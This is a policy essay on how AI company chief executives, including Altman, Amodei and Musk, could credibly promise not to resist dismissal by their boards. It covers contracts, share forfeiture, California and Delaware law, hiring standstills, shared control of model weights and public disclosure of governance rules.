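A *non-resistance commitment* is a chief executive's promise not to use staff, investors, partners or control of systems to defeat a valid dismissal. It covers only conduct, because others can check whether the executive withheld a password or negotiated jobs for the staff, but not whether the executive privately accepted the decision.

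| Act | Under the promise | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing to the directors | Permitted | They may have the facts wrong, and they can still refuse |
| Suing over a defective vote | Permitted | The promise covers only valid dismissals, and a judge decides |
| Stating disagreement with the decision | Permitted | A former chief executive should be able to answer an accusation |
| Speaking publicly to staff | Disputed | Staff deserve to hear both sides, but a speech can start a walkout |
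| Appealing to investors | Disputed | Investors may have votes, but they can also threaten to withhold money |
| Organising a mass departure | Excluded | It makes the decision too costly to keep, whatever its merits |
| Withholding access to systems | Excluded | The systems belong to the company |
| Arranging for a partner to hire the staff | Excluded | It makes a threat to leave much easier to carry out |

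The promise would also have to rule out preparations for resisting removal. A chief executive who lines up a partner months in advance, in case of dismissal, has already weakened the board by the time it votes.

It is hard to say whether speaking to staff counts as resistance, because a popular leader may not need to ask for anything. Amodei says he talks to the whole company for an hour every two weeks. He told Bloomberg Originals that having 3,000 people on the same page as him was "an incredible amplifier". If someone in that position told the staff that the directors had made a disastrous mistake, many might take it as a call to act. A workable rule would allow one written statement, sent to the directors and the staff at the same time. It would forbid calling employees privately about the dismissal or asking them to sign something, stop work or leave.

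A promise not to resist could still allow a dismissed chief executive to ask shareholders to elect different directors, which is the remedy the law provides. It could rule out asking a major investor to withhold money or computing power until the board gives in, since that is much the same as organising a walkout.

The promise also needs an end date. The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, although nobody had dismissed them. Dario Amodei says that when people disagree and do not trust each other, the natural solution is for each side to go off and do its own thing (Bloomberg Originals' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026)). A ban of about six months on hiring former colleagues would cover the period when a rival job offer could force the board to reverse itself, while a permanent ban would protect the company from competition long after the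 dispute was over.

### What a board would gain

Without some such promise, the board's power to dismiss a chief executive depends partly on the chief executive's consent. One with a loyal staff and a rich partner can treat the vote as the start of a negotiation. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a similar lesson from OpenAI and warns that it is "dangerous to assume" that real power in an AI company matches the documents.

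A failed dismissal can also weaken a company's safeguards. Lawfare reports that almost half of OpenAI's AI safety researchers left after the original board was replaced, though they may have had several reasons. The same article cites the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita's view that internal safeguards will not survive unless some power in the company's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive. A promise not to resist removal could make such a power easier to use where it already exists, but would not create one.

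A chief executive who means to accept removal should lose little by promising not to resist it, since the promise forbids only things that person would not do anyway. One who plans to fight has more to lose, so a refusal to promise is some evidence of that plan. However, an insincere chief executive could make the promise and break it.

Even a promise that no court would enforce could change what other people do. If the chief executive has told the staff for years not to revolt on his behalf, each employee has less reason to expect the others to revolt, and so less reason to join in. A partner company considering a mass job offer to the staff would also know that the chief executive had promised not to take part.

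The promise might also make directors less secretive. At both Allegro and OpenAI, directors kept their plans from the chief executive because they feared how he would react. If they trusted a chief executive not to fight, they could investigate openly and hear the other side before voting. The chief executive would then be less likely to lose the job over a misunderstanding, so even one who thinks mostly about self-protection has a reason to make the promise.

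Helen Toner's view of the 2023 dismissal supports the promise but also shows its weakness. She said in November 2026 that she would of course vote the same way again. She added that we are in bad shape if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, and that she wants different structures involving more people (Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026)). Altman has expressed a similar view, testifying that he and his co-founders created OpenAI partly because they believed no single person should control human-level AI, Quartz reported. But a promise not to resist also depends on one person's word, so it can support a structure like the one Toner wants but would be a poor replacement for it.

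### When the board is wrong

Directors may be mistaken, and OpenAI's directors relied heavily on second-hand evidence. Nobody outside the board could replace them, and a judge would probably not have asked whether their decision was wise. Fried and Reiter call directors of this kind "agents without principals" because they answer to nobody and have no financial incentive to pursue the mission well. On this view, resistance was the only remedy for a mistaken removal.

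This is a serious objection, but a staff revolt is a bad way to find out whether a board is wrong. OpenAI's staff had not seen the directors' evidence when they signed the letter. They would have had the same shares to protect and the same offer from Microsoft even if every allegation against Altman had been true and fully documented. The promise would still let the chief executive argue, publish a defence and sue. But it lacks a quick way to correct directors who have acted on bad information and will not listen, and a good version would have to include one.

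### The staff's own right to leave

A promise that stopped employees from walking out would remove a check on both bad boards and bad managers. Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that the technical staff of AI companies may be the most powerful workforce in modern history, and that a few committed people can affect how a company develops its models.

But the promise binds only the chief executive, so employees could still write a letter, demand an explanation or move to a competitor. They would have to organise this without the chief executive's contacts or knowledge of the company's finances, but they can do so if Brookings is right that a small group is enough.

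The distinction may be hard to keep in practice. Staff will ask a dismissed chief executive for advice, and they may read a refusal to answer as a signal too. The written statement could make clear that employees should make up their own minds and that the chief executive will not advise them.

### When silence could ruin the company

According to Quartz, Altman testified about the 2023 crisis, "I was watching it about to be destroyed." A chief executive who has promised to keep quiet might have to let investors and researchers leave when a brief statement could persuade them to stay.

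The promise forbids acts meant to defeat the dismissal, but it can still let the outgoing chief executive ask everyone to keep working under the successor, which would help the dismissal succeed. A good version would require the chief executive to help with the handover and, if the board asks, to make that request publicly. This would probably steady a company more than silence would. Much of the danger to OpenAI came from the staff's threat to leave, which a chief executive who wanted the company to survive could have discouraged.

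Some companies might collapse anyway because investors lose confidence in directors who dismissed a successful leader. The chief executive can warn the board of this risk before the vote, and the board then decides whether to accept it.

### Whether a secure chief executive is more honest

A chief executive who is easy to dismiss has a reason to hide problems. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026), an economics paper published by the London School of Economics, works out when this makes it worthwhile to protect one from dismissal.

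In this model, a chief executive looks for a business deal and then learns whether he or she can assess it alone. One who can't may ask the board for help, which usually works, or keep quiet and let the deal fail. But asking reveals that the chief executive is probably less able than a replacement, so a board willing to dismiss chief executives will dismiss one who asks.

Call the bonus for a successful deal *w*, and the value the chief executive puts on keeping the job *B*. The board's help works with probability *h*, and the board is tough enough to dismiss with probability *p*. A chief executive who is stuck will ask for help only if

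*h* × *w* + (1 − *p*) × *B* ≥ *B*.

Chief executives gain from speaking up only if the expected bonus (*h* × *w*), plus the value of the job (*B*) multiplied by the chance of keeping it, is at least the value of keeping the job for certain by staying quiet. This holds when the chance of dismissal, *p*, is at most *h* × *w* / *B*, so the board must not be too likely to dismiss them.

The following example puts the proportions from Ferreira and Li's illustration of the model into dollars. Suppose the job is worth $48 million to the chief executive, the bonus is $40 million and the board's help works 60% of the time. Asking for help then brings an expected bonus of $24 million. If the board is tough half the time, the chief executive also has a 50% chance of keeping the job, which adds another $24 million. The total is $48 million, the same as the value of staying silent. If the board is tough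 more than half the time, the chief executive doesn't ask for help.

The shareholders in this example therefore do best with a board that keeps a weak chief executive half the time. They would gain from a replacement once they knew the chief executive was weak, but they accept some poor leaders in return for hearing about problems.

Access to AI makes the problem worse. If the chief executive can privately consult an AI system that solves 20% of the deals he or she cannot, staying silent offers some chance of a bonus. The board then has to be gentler to make speaking up as attractive. The best probability of a tough board falls from 50% to about 28%, and the bonus falls to about $33 million. That probability falls further if AI also makes the chief executive better at assessing deals unaided. The head of a leading AI company presumably has better AI advice than almost anyone.

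The model gives a limited reason against a promise not to resist. If staff revolts would defeat half of all dismissals, a board that always votes to dismiss a weak chief executive succeeds only half the time. If a promise stopped the revolts, every dismissal would succeed, and the chief executive in the example would then hide the problem.

But in the model, shareholders decide in advance how much protection to give. A chief executive who can start a revolt takes protection without their agreement. The protection a revolt gives also depends on the chief executive's popularity, and it covers someone who hid a problem as well as someone who reported it. A board that wants to encourage honesty could protect it directly, for example by agreeing not to dismiss a chief executive solely because of a safety problem they promptly reported.

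In the model, shareholders do best with a board that always dismisses a weak chief executive if their gain from the replacement is more than about 2.7 times what the job is worth to its holder. They would then raise the bonus so that the chief executive still shared information. In the example, the gain is about $67 million, or 1.4 times the value of the job, which is below that threshold. At an AI company, the gain from replacing a reckless leader could be enormous if it includes avoided harm to outsiders, but the shareholders setting the terms might not count that harm.

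The higher bonus works because the model's chief executive receives it for a successful deal even after being dismissed. If the job is worth $48 million and help works 60% of the time, an $80 million bonus would make asking for help worthwhile even if dismissal were certain. In practice, a company could let chief executives keep certain pay if they report a serious problem and lose it if they conceal one. They would then have a reason to report honestly even if they were easy to remove.

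The model is theoretical and has not been tested against data on real boards. It has one director and two periods, and its chief executive hides a lack of ability. OpenAI's directors believed their chief executive was misleading them about safety procedures, and the model gives little reason to think that greater job security would stop a chief executive from doing that.

### A promise with conditions

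The objections about mistaken boards suggest attaching conditions to the promise. It might bind only after a valid vote, written reasons from the directors and a short review by someone outside the company. These conditions would have made the promise useless at OpenAI, where Altman was back within five days. A two-week review would still have been going on, so Altman would have been free to do anything the promise was meant to prevent.

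The promise should therefore take effect at the moment of the vote and lapse if the board fails to do its part. One possible timetable, with invented deadlines, is this:

1. **On the day of the vote**, the chief executive hands over all access and stops any excluded activity. The dismissal takes effect at once, so a board facing an emergency loses no time.
2. **Within two days**, the directors give the chief executive their reasons in writing and publish a summary for the staff. If they don't, the chief executive is free to campaign against them, but still may not withhold access to systems.
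3. **Within two weeks**, a reviewer whom the board and the chief executive chose together in advance reports on whether the vote was valid, whether the directors acted in good faith and checked their main claims, and whether they heard the chief executive's reply.
4. **After the report**, the promise lasts another six months if the reviewer finds no serious fault. Otherwise the directors must vote again with the report in front of them, and if they refuse, the promise ends.

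The reviewer should not decide whether the dismissal was wise. That would give one outsider the board's power, and both sides would fight over who the reviewer should be.

The chief executive should also promise not to take the job back before the review is finished. This may do more to prevent a walkout than the ban on organising one, because OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in order to get Altman reinstated. If he had said on the first day that he would not return for at least two weeks, they would have had much less to gain from an ultimatum that weekend. The delay would be harmful if the directors had made an obvious mistake, but an interim chief executive can run most companies for two weeks.

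OpenAI's directors would have found these conditions demanding, which is part of their purpose. They would have needed written reasons by Sunday, November 19. They could have included what they knew first-hand, such as the surprise launch of ChatGPT, and shown the reviewer Murati's evidence in confidence. The reviewer would probably have criticised them for not hearing from Altman, as the law firm WilmerHale did four months later, but they could have corrected that while the decision still stood.

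A promise from Altman not to resist removal might not have saved the directors who fired him. It would not have bound Microsoft, and OpenAI's staff would still have worried about their share sale. Altman's cooperation would have removed one source of pressure on the board, perhaps the largest, but the others could have been enough to defeat it.

Other cases suggest that the conditions would sometimes help the board. At Altumind, directors removed two officers without proper notice and learned of the fault from a judge months later. A reviewer could have found it within days, and the directors could then have held a proper vote. But a review without a promise can give the chief executive longer to fight. Market Basket's directors investigated before they dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas, and he used the time after his suspension to campaign against them through intermediaries.

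The promise not to resist removal could include an exception for cases where directors dismiss a chief executive because a government or a powerful investor has threatened them. Without it, the promise would help whoever made the threat. Amodei told Bloomberg Originals that he was scared of companies having this technology and also of government having it. The chief executive should not decide whether the exception applies, since almost anyone who loses such a job can find an outside interest to blame. The reviewer could decide it as part of the question about good faith.

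### What each leader would have to promise

The same words would mean different things at different companies, because the three men have different ways to undo a dismissal.

When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023, his main strength was that staff and Microsoft wanted him back. A promise from him not to resist removal would therefore mostly need to cover how he dealt with staff and partners and whether he sought to return.

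A promise about walkouts would not be enough for Amodei, because Anthropic's founders and employees can apparently overrule the trust lawfully by voting together. He would also need to promise not to ask either group to use that procedure to restore him, and not to cast his own founder's vote for that purpose. The other founders could still act if they thought the trust had gone badly wrong.

Musk could make the ordinary promise not to resist removal at SpaceX without giving up anything, since the directors cannot dismiss him. A meaningful promise would have to cover his votes. He could commit to voting his Class B shares for his own removal whenever a majority of the directors asked him to, and to not removing those directors afterwards.

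## Ways to make the promise binding

A chief executive who successfully resists removal, despite promising not to, goes back to running the company that would have to enforce the promise. If Altman had signed such a promise before November 2023, enforcing it would have fallen to a board most of whose members had joined as part of the deal that reinstated him. To be binding, the promise therefore needs an enforcer the chief executive cannot take over, or a penalty that takes effect before the dispute is settled.

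No leading AI company has published a contract of this kind, though ordinary companies use many of its parts, often for other purposes.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment term against resisting | Vote to dismiss | The company, or an outside body with a right to sue | Only proposed |
| Forfeiture of unvested shares | Proven resistance | An independent holder of the shares | Used elsewhere, mainly for misconduct or competing |
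| Resignation as director | Loss of the chief executive's job | The company, through a judge if necessary | Used elsewhere |
| Shareholders' promise to vote a former chief executive off the board | Loss of the job | Any shareholder who signed | Used elsewhere |
| Loss of votes in a founders' company | Loss of the job | The other founders | Used elsewhere, unclear at Anthropic |
| Partner's promise not to hire staff in bulk | Change of chief executive | The company | Used elsewhere in service contracts |
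| Retention payments | Staying until a set date | Each employee | Used elsewhere |
| Fixed rules for a staff share sale | Dismissal during the sale | The company and the sellers | Only proposed |
| Named interim chief executive | Vacancy | The board | Used elsewhere |
| Shared control of model weights | Every request for access | Security staff | In use at Anthropic, against theft |

### The employment contract

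The chief executive could sign the promise as part of an employment contract, which would list the forbidden acts and require help with the handover. If the chief executive broke the contract, the company could sue for damages or ask a court to order the chief executive to stop.

For the promise to stay enforceable after a reversal, someone else needs the right to sue. OpenAI could add the promise to its memorandum with the California Attorney General, since OpenAI cannot end that memorandum on its own. Anthropic could make the Long-Term Benefit Trust a party to the contract and set aside money for the trust's lawyers.

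Slow enforcement would still be a problem, because proving who phoned which employees takes much longer than the five days Altman took to return. The contract would work best against acts that leave a clear record, such as refusing to hand over an account.

### What California will not enforce

Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, and California voids most contracts that limit where people can work after leaving a job. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow limits. So a board there cannot stop a dismissed chief executive from immediately joining Microsoft or starting a competitor.

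The law on recruiting former colleagues is less settled. In *Loral v. Moyes* (1985), a California appeal court enforced a former executive's promise not to raid the company's staff. In *AMN Healthcare v. Aya* (2018), another appeal court struck down a ban on recruiting former colleagues and doubted that *Loral* was still valid after *Edwards*. A six-month ban on hiring former staff would therefore probably be unenforceable. Since 2024, an employer that tries to enforce a void restriction also risks a lawsuit from the former employee, even if they signed the contract in another state.

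Much of the promise would still be binding, because handing over passwords and keeping secrets do not restrict anyone's career. California also lets employers require loyalty from current employees, so a board could remove the chief executive from office but keep them on the payroll as an adviser for six months. The adviser could resign at any time, but would then lose any pay and shares that depended on staying.

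Cancelling shares if the former chief executive joins a competitor is riskier. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), Delaware's Supreme Court let a firm withhold payments from former partners who competed with it. California courts have treated similar penalties as unlawful restraints, so the two sides would probably fight over which state's law applied. A company would do better to penalise the chief executive for withholding access or organising a walkout while in office. Any limit on speech must leave the former chief executive free to report dangers to regulators.

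### The seat on the board

Dismissing a chief executive does not remove them from the board. According to a footnote in NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Voting Agreement* (2024), a template from the US venture capital trade association, even a director who stops turning up is still a director.

The chief executive could sign a letter in advance resigning from the board. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the resignation could take effect upon dismissal as chief executive. But the only resignation the statute expressly allows to be irrevocable is one that depends on the director failing to win a specified vote for re-election. Companies use those letters to require directors to win a majority, according to H2O, a free legal casebook site. A chief executive who heard that a dismissal was coming could probably withdraw an ordinary letter before it took effect. The employment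 contract could forbid this, but it is uncertain whether a judge would enforce that term against a director.

The letter should also take effect without the board's approval, because a board under pressure from staff could refuse to accept a popular chief executive's resignation. In *City of Westland v. Axcelis*, which the corporate lawyer Martin Lipton discusses in *Delaware Provides Guidance on Majority Vote Resignations*, a board had refused to accept the resignations of directors who failed to win a majority.

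A promise from the shareholders is more secure. In the NVCA template, one board seat belongs to whoever is chief executive. If that person loses the job, the shareholders who signed must promptly vote them off the board and the new chief executive on. One company's filed agreement, available on CapEdge, includes this clause and names Owen Hughes as the chief executive in the seat.

At Anthropic, the Founder LLC would need to sign the agreement, because its votes largely decide who fills Amodei's seat. The founders might still delay or refuse to act, and Amodei would keep his vote until they acted or a judge forced them to. OpenAI Group does not need such an agreement because the OpenAI Foundation can replace its directors.

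### Votes in a founders' company

The same template has an optional rule that lets the founders who still work for the company choose one director together. In another version, a named founder keeps a board seat only while still an employee, and the drafters point out that a majority of the board may control whether the founder stays employed.

A clear rule would suspend a founder's vote in the Founder LLC as soon as the board dismissed that founder. The founders would adopt it by amending the LLC's agreement, and the trust would need a right to block later amendments, or the founders could repeal the rule when it was about to apply. Anthropic may already have such a rule. Financial Express calls the people who vote in the LLC "continuing founders", which may mean that they must still work at Anthropic.

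The rule could give the board too much power if eligibility depended on employment. The founders lose their special share if fewer than three of them remain eligible for long enough, so directors could end founder control by dismissing five of the seven. A narrower rule would suspend a dismissed founder's vote for one year, only on questions about that founder's return or the trust's powers, and would still count the founder toward the minimum of three. It would not stop the other six from voting as the dismissed founder wanted.

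### How large a forfeiture would have to be

Unvested shares are shares that a person will own only after staying for a set time or meeting a target. Dismissal usually cancels them, which gives the chief executive a reason to fight for reinstatement. A company that wants a quiet departure has to let the shares keep vesting after a dismissal and cancel them only if the chief executive resists.

Suppose a chief executive has $1 billion in shares that nobody can take away and $300 million in unvested shares. Keeping the job is worth another $400 million to them, counting pay, influence and enjoyment. Let *J* be the value of keeping the job, *q* the chance that resistance succeeds, and *F* the amount forfeited.

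If the forfeiture is final, a chief executive who resists removal gains *q* × *J* on average and loses *F* for certain, so accepting removal is the better choice when *F* is at least *q* × *J*. If a friendly new board can give the shares back, the chief executive loses them only when resistance fails, so *F* must be at least *q* × *J* / (1 − *q*).

| Chance that resistance succeeds | Forfeiture needed if it is final | Forfeiture needed if a new board can undo it |
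|---|---|---|
| 25% | $100 million | $133 million |
| 50% | $200 million | $400 million |
| 80% | $320 million | $1.6 billion |
| 90% | $360 million | $3.6 billion |

Losing the $300 million in unvested shares is enough to deter a chief executive who has a 50% chance of defeating the directors, but only if the forfeiture is final. At 80%, even a final forfeiture falls slightly short. A penalty that a new board can undo hardly restrains a chief executive who is almost sure to win.

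The company could make the forfeiture final by placing the shares with an independent holder, who would give them to a charity if the chief executive were shown to have resisted removal. Someone outside the company would have to judge the evidence, and the terms would have to stop the company from granting replacement shares later.

A chief executive who expects the successor to do badly is also harder to deter. If the chief executive expects the successor to reduce the value of the $1 billion holding by a fifth, winning is worth $600 million instead of $400 million. The final forfeiture needed at even odds then rises to $300 million, which is the entire unvested amount. Someone convinced that the successor will endanger humanity may resist whatever the financial penalty.

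Great wealth has a similar effect. Suppose people would give up about a tenth of their wealth to keep a job they love. Someone with $100 million would give up $10 million. If the chance of success were 80%, an $8 million forfeiture would deter them. Someone with $20 billion would give up $2 billion, so the forfeiture would have to be $1.6 billion.

Amodei is in roughly that position. Prospectus figures in Financial Express show him with about 237 million shares after the listing, worth $19.7 billion at the offer price of $83. Options and restricted stock units make up at most $234 million of that, just over 1%. Prospectus share tables usually leave out awards that vest more than 60 days after the table's date, so he may have more to lose than these figures show. But he has pledged 80% of his equity to charity, and if he lost shares he meant to give away, he would mainly lose the choice of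 who receives them.

Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI to forfeit. But the Delaware Code lets a company "secure the fidelity" of its officers "by bond or otherwise", so OpenAI could ask him to deposit some of his other investments with an independent holder and forfeit them if he broke his promise. This would be an unusual use of a bond, and a judge might refuse to enforce it if the amount far exceeded the harm the company could expect. Altman would also have little reason to agree unless he wanted to show that he meant his promise.

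A forfeiture also costs the company money. In the example, shareholders pay $300 million to someone the board has just dismissed, perhaps for lying to it. An exception for fraud would make the payment less objectionable, but a dishonest chief executive would then have less to lose by fighting removal.

### What founders usually negotiate

Founders normally bargain for terms that make them harder to remove. The law firm DarrowEverett's *Lessons For Founders From Sam Altman’s Short-Lived OpenAI Ouster* recommends super-voting shares, a veto over one's own removal, a contract that allows dismissal only for cause, and severance large enough to deter a board. In Delaware, the contract and severance mostly make a dismissal more expensive, while super-voting shares and a veto can stop or reverse it.

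The same devices could support removal if they had different triggers. DarrowEverett notes that super-voting shares often convert when a founder transfers them, as SpaceX's do, and a charter could make dismissal another trigger. Facebook proposed a limited version in 2016, under which Zuckerberg's super-voting shares would have converted if he resigned or the company dismissed him for cause. The proposal was part of a wider share plan that Facebook dropped in 2017 after shareholders sued.

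*Misalignment Under the Radar*, a review of less visible ways to give insiders control, also describes arrangements in which employees permanently hand their votes to company insiders. A founder could instead give an independent trustee the right to cast the founder's votes on his or her own reinstatement. This is only a proposal, and under Delaware law a voting proxy can be irrevocable only if its holder has a sufficient interest of their own, so a formal voting trust might be safer.

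Investors have not put much pressure on founders to accept such terms. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. The founders of the most promising companies can demand the most control, so the figures do not show that control caused the better returns. But they help explain why a board is more likely to get a promise when the chief executive wants something from it, such as a new share grant, than when it relies on investors to insist.

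### Partners and investors

A chief executive's promise does not bind a cloud provider that wants to hire the company's staff, as Microsoft did in 2023. A standstill agreement would have required Microsoft to wait before hiring them in large numbers. For example, a provider could agree that for 60 days after a change of chief executive, it would make no blanket job offer and hire no more than 20 of the company's technical staff.

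Competition law makes this risky. US authorities treat a standalone agreement between employers not to hire each other's workers as illegal, whatever its effects, and have said they may prosecute it as a crime. In 2015 Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel agreed to pay $415 million to settle employees' claims over such agreements. A pact among all the leading AI companies would look much like those agreements, and a safety motive would probably not make it legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's defense that its limits on price competition protected the public from unsafe work.

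Courts are more likely to accept a hiring limit that a legitimate partnership reasonably needs. A federal appeals court upheld one between two healthcare staffing companies in 2021 because it supported their collaboration. OpenAI and Microsoft could argue that they share secrets and staff contacts, and that neither could do so safely if the other might hire its whole workforce. But a California court refused in 2007 to enforce a consulting firm's no-hire clause because it covered even employees who had never worked for the client. A limit covering all staff could fail for the same reason.

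The partner could instead agree to limits on how it uses OpenAI's technology, since Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models was part of its appeal to the staff. A licence could bar the partner, for six months after a dismissal, from giving OpenAI's unpublished research to a new unit led by the former chief executive. Employees would remain free to leave, but a mass move would be less useful to them and to the partner. Competition lawyers would still need to review this term.

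Investors could separately promise to pay the money they had already committed, and cloud providers could promise to keep supplying computing power, for 90 days no matter who was in charge. Both would probably demand something in return, and an exception for fraud or insolvency. A standstill would also remove some of the pressure that could make the directors reconsider a wrong decision.

### Retention payments and share sales

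A retention payment rewards employees for staying until a certain date. In the earlier example of the staff letter, employees did better by signing if the board was more than 50% likely to give in. Suppose the company promises $300,000 to everyone who is still there six months after a dismissal. Keeping quiet is then worth $1.8 million instead of $1.5 million, and signing is better only if the board is more than 80% likely to give in.

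That figure assumes the payment lapses if the old chief executive returns. If the company pays it either way, giving in also becomes worth $300,000 more, and the threshold is only about 62%. Staff might see a payment that lapses as a bribe, so a board would do better to adopt it years before any dispute. Paying 770 employees would cost $231 million.

Even the stricter version fails if an outside company offers to replace all the shares employees would lose by leaving. The payment would then have to exceed the $500,000 each employee gains from a successful letter, or $385 million in total. A smaller programme could focus on senior people, whom others follow. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), the executives Murati, Lightcap and Jason Kwon signed the 2023 letter.

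OpenAI's planned share sale gave staff another reason to want the chief executive's dismissal reversed quickly in 2023. Before opening a sale, a company could agree with the buyers that dismissing the chief executive would pause the sale for 60 days, and that it would then resume at a price set by an independent valuer. Employees would then know that the sale did not depend on the chief executive's return. They might still get a lower price, and buyers could refuse to sign if they were investing mainly because of the chief executive.

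Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so no agreement can fix their price after a dismissal. The company can still stop directors, senior managers and the former chief executive from trading until it publishes its reasons, because they may know things other investors don't.

### Accounts, model weights and communications

The board can pass a resolution that names an interim chief executive and a substitute and takes effect when the job falls vacant. It can change the resolution at any meeting. Both people should agree in writing to serve after a dismissal, though that would not stop an interim chief from working to bring the old one back.

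The interim chief also needs working control of the company. Banks must know who can approve payments, and cloud providers must know whose orders to follow. Their contracts could require them to follow the latest board resolution, certified by a named director, until a judge rules otherwise. Without that term, a provider might freeze the account if two people both claimed to be in charge. At Anthropic, Reed Hastings, whom KSL identifies as the lead independent director, would be a better choice to certify the resolution than Daniela Amodei.

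Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, need particular care because a person with access could copy them as well as lock others out. Anthropic said in 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to its weights. That protects against a lone thief, but two people who report to the chief executive could act together on the chief executive's behalf.

A stronger system would divide access among five people and require approval from any three of them. A chief executive with one ally could not use the weights without a third person's approval, or stop the other three from using them. A chief executive with two allies could use the weights and block the others, so at least three of the five should be people who do not report to the chief executive. The internet's naming system already uses this method for its master key, requiring at least three of seven outside key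 holders to take part.

The company should also be able to end the former chief executive's control of email and staff channels as soon as the vote ends, and let the interim chief executive address all staff within an hour. It could test this once a year, while the chief executive is on holiday, by having the deputy make a payment, restart a model and write to all staff without asking for a password.

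## How outsiders can check that the promise and the power are real

A company can rehearse a handover every year without outsiders learning how it went. Customers, regulators and the public have little information for judging whether a board could really dismiss its chief executive. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that AI companies are "not required to make very much public" about how they govern themselves.

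Anyone relying on a board's power, or on a chief executive's promise not to resist it, needs to establish that the rule exists, that no other document cancels it, and that people would follow it under pressure.

### Why the evidence gets weaker

One document can prove that a rule exists. Anyone holding OpenAI Group's bylaws could look up how many votes a dismissal takes.

Showing that nothing cancels the rule is harder, because that is a claim about every other document, including ones the outsider has never heard of. A charter might leave dismissal to the board while a separate contract with a founder commits the board not to use that power. Sometimes the documents conflict with each other. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the chief executive the final decision on releasing a model. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not revised the framework to include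 the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release. Someone who read only the framework would misjudge who has the final decision. Each document a company publishes leaves fewer places for a conflicting term, but publishing documents can't rule out an unwritten understanding.

Outsiders can only predict whether people would follow the rule in a future crisis, and the people who know most have reasons to sound reassuring. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law lecturer, told Stokel-Walker that relying on Anthropic's five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In early November 2023, OpenAI would probably have passed both checks on its documents, because a majority of its directors could dismiss Altman and no known agreement prevented it. The board dismissed him later that month, but the staff and Microsoft undid the dismissal.

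Suppose an outsider is 99% sure that a rule exists, 85% sure that nothing cancels it if it exists, and 50% sure that people would follow it if both are true. These numbers are invented, but multiplying them gives a 42% chance that the rule would work. Publishing the rule in full would raise that chance only to about 43%. Raising confidence that people would follow the rule from 50% to 70% would bring it to 59%, but companies publish very little about how people would behave.

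### What public filings show

Anyone can order a Delaware company's charter from the state. One buyer paid $60 for the March 2025 version of Anthropic's. But companies do not file their bylaws with the state, so a board can keep a rule private by putting it in the bylaws instead of the charter.

Charities have to disclose more than public benefit corporations do. Their annual tax returns are public, and so are their applications for tax exemption, which normally include the bylaws. That is probably why The Economist could cite OpenAI's 2016 bylaws and name its earliest directors when it covered Altman's dismissal. A public benefit corporation doesn't have to make these documents public, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted when someone asked him for Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's tax filings. When OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, the rule for dismissing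 its chief executive moved to a company that has to publish much less.

A company that lists its shares must file far more with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, including its charter, its bylaws, any voting trust agreement and its top executives' employment contracts. If the chief executive's contract included a commitment not to resist removal, that commitment would therefore become public. A private deal between the chief executive and a cloud provider might not, because the company would not be a party to it.

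The company partly controls the timing. It can keep its draft prospectus confidential until 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic submitted its draft on June 1, 2026 and published the prospectus on October 26. Reporters had seen a copy by late September, so The Straits Times could describe the founders' special share a month early. SpaceX published its prospectus in May with Musk's share of the votes left blank.

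OpenAI, too, submitted a confidential draft in June, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). But Altman said in September that the company would not list until it could make confident safety claims about its models, because investors' expectations might otherwise compete with safety (Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*). That is a sensible reason to wait, though OpenAI can keep the draft, and any bylaws filed with it, confidential while it waits.

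Once a company has listed, it must report its chief executive's departure within four business days, but it does not have to give a reason. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must describe the disagreement, so the public may learn more when a dismissed chief executive also quits the board in protest. The four-day deadline is too slow to help in a crisis like OpenAI's. If it had applied in November 2023, it would have fallen after the directors agreed to take Altman back.

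The same four-day deadline applies to most bylaw changes. If Anthropic or SpaceX adopted a two-thirds rule today, the public should know within about a week.

### What officials, shareholders and courts can find out

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can learn more about OpenAI than the public. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires members of one of the Foundation's committees to be available to meet state officials twice a year, and senior managers of OpenAI Group to be available every quarter. When the Foundation gives notice of a major change, it must include all material facts, and the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review them. The Delaware Department of Justice gets advance notice of significant changes in governance. Neither agreement requires the officials to share what they learn.

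OpenAI signed the California memorandum on October 27, 2025, the same month it adopted the two-thirds rule. The memorandum contains nothing about the vote needed to dismiss the chief executive. State officials may have seen the new bylaws during their review, but nobody could have learned from the memorandum alone that the threshold had changed.

The memorandum also rules out any "other understandings, oral or otherwise", but that clause covers only the agreement between the state and OpenAI's nonprofit, so it would not reveal a deal between Altman and an investor. The state records that it is relying solely on what OpenAI told it. The memorandum is therefore strong evidence of what OpenAI promised, but much weaker evidence that nothing conflicts with those promises.

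OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain listed eight topics that the first report should cover, including how directors who sit on both boards handle their divided loyalties and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. The list omits the vote needed to dismiss Altman, which OpenAI could disclose by publishing one bylaw.

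Delaware law also lets a shareholder with a proper purpose inspect a company's bylaws, its board minutes and any agreement made under section 122(18) that restricts the board. An OpenAI employee who owns shares might be able to get the bylaws this way, but the company could insist that the employee keep them confidential.

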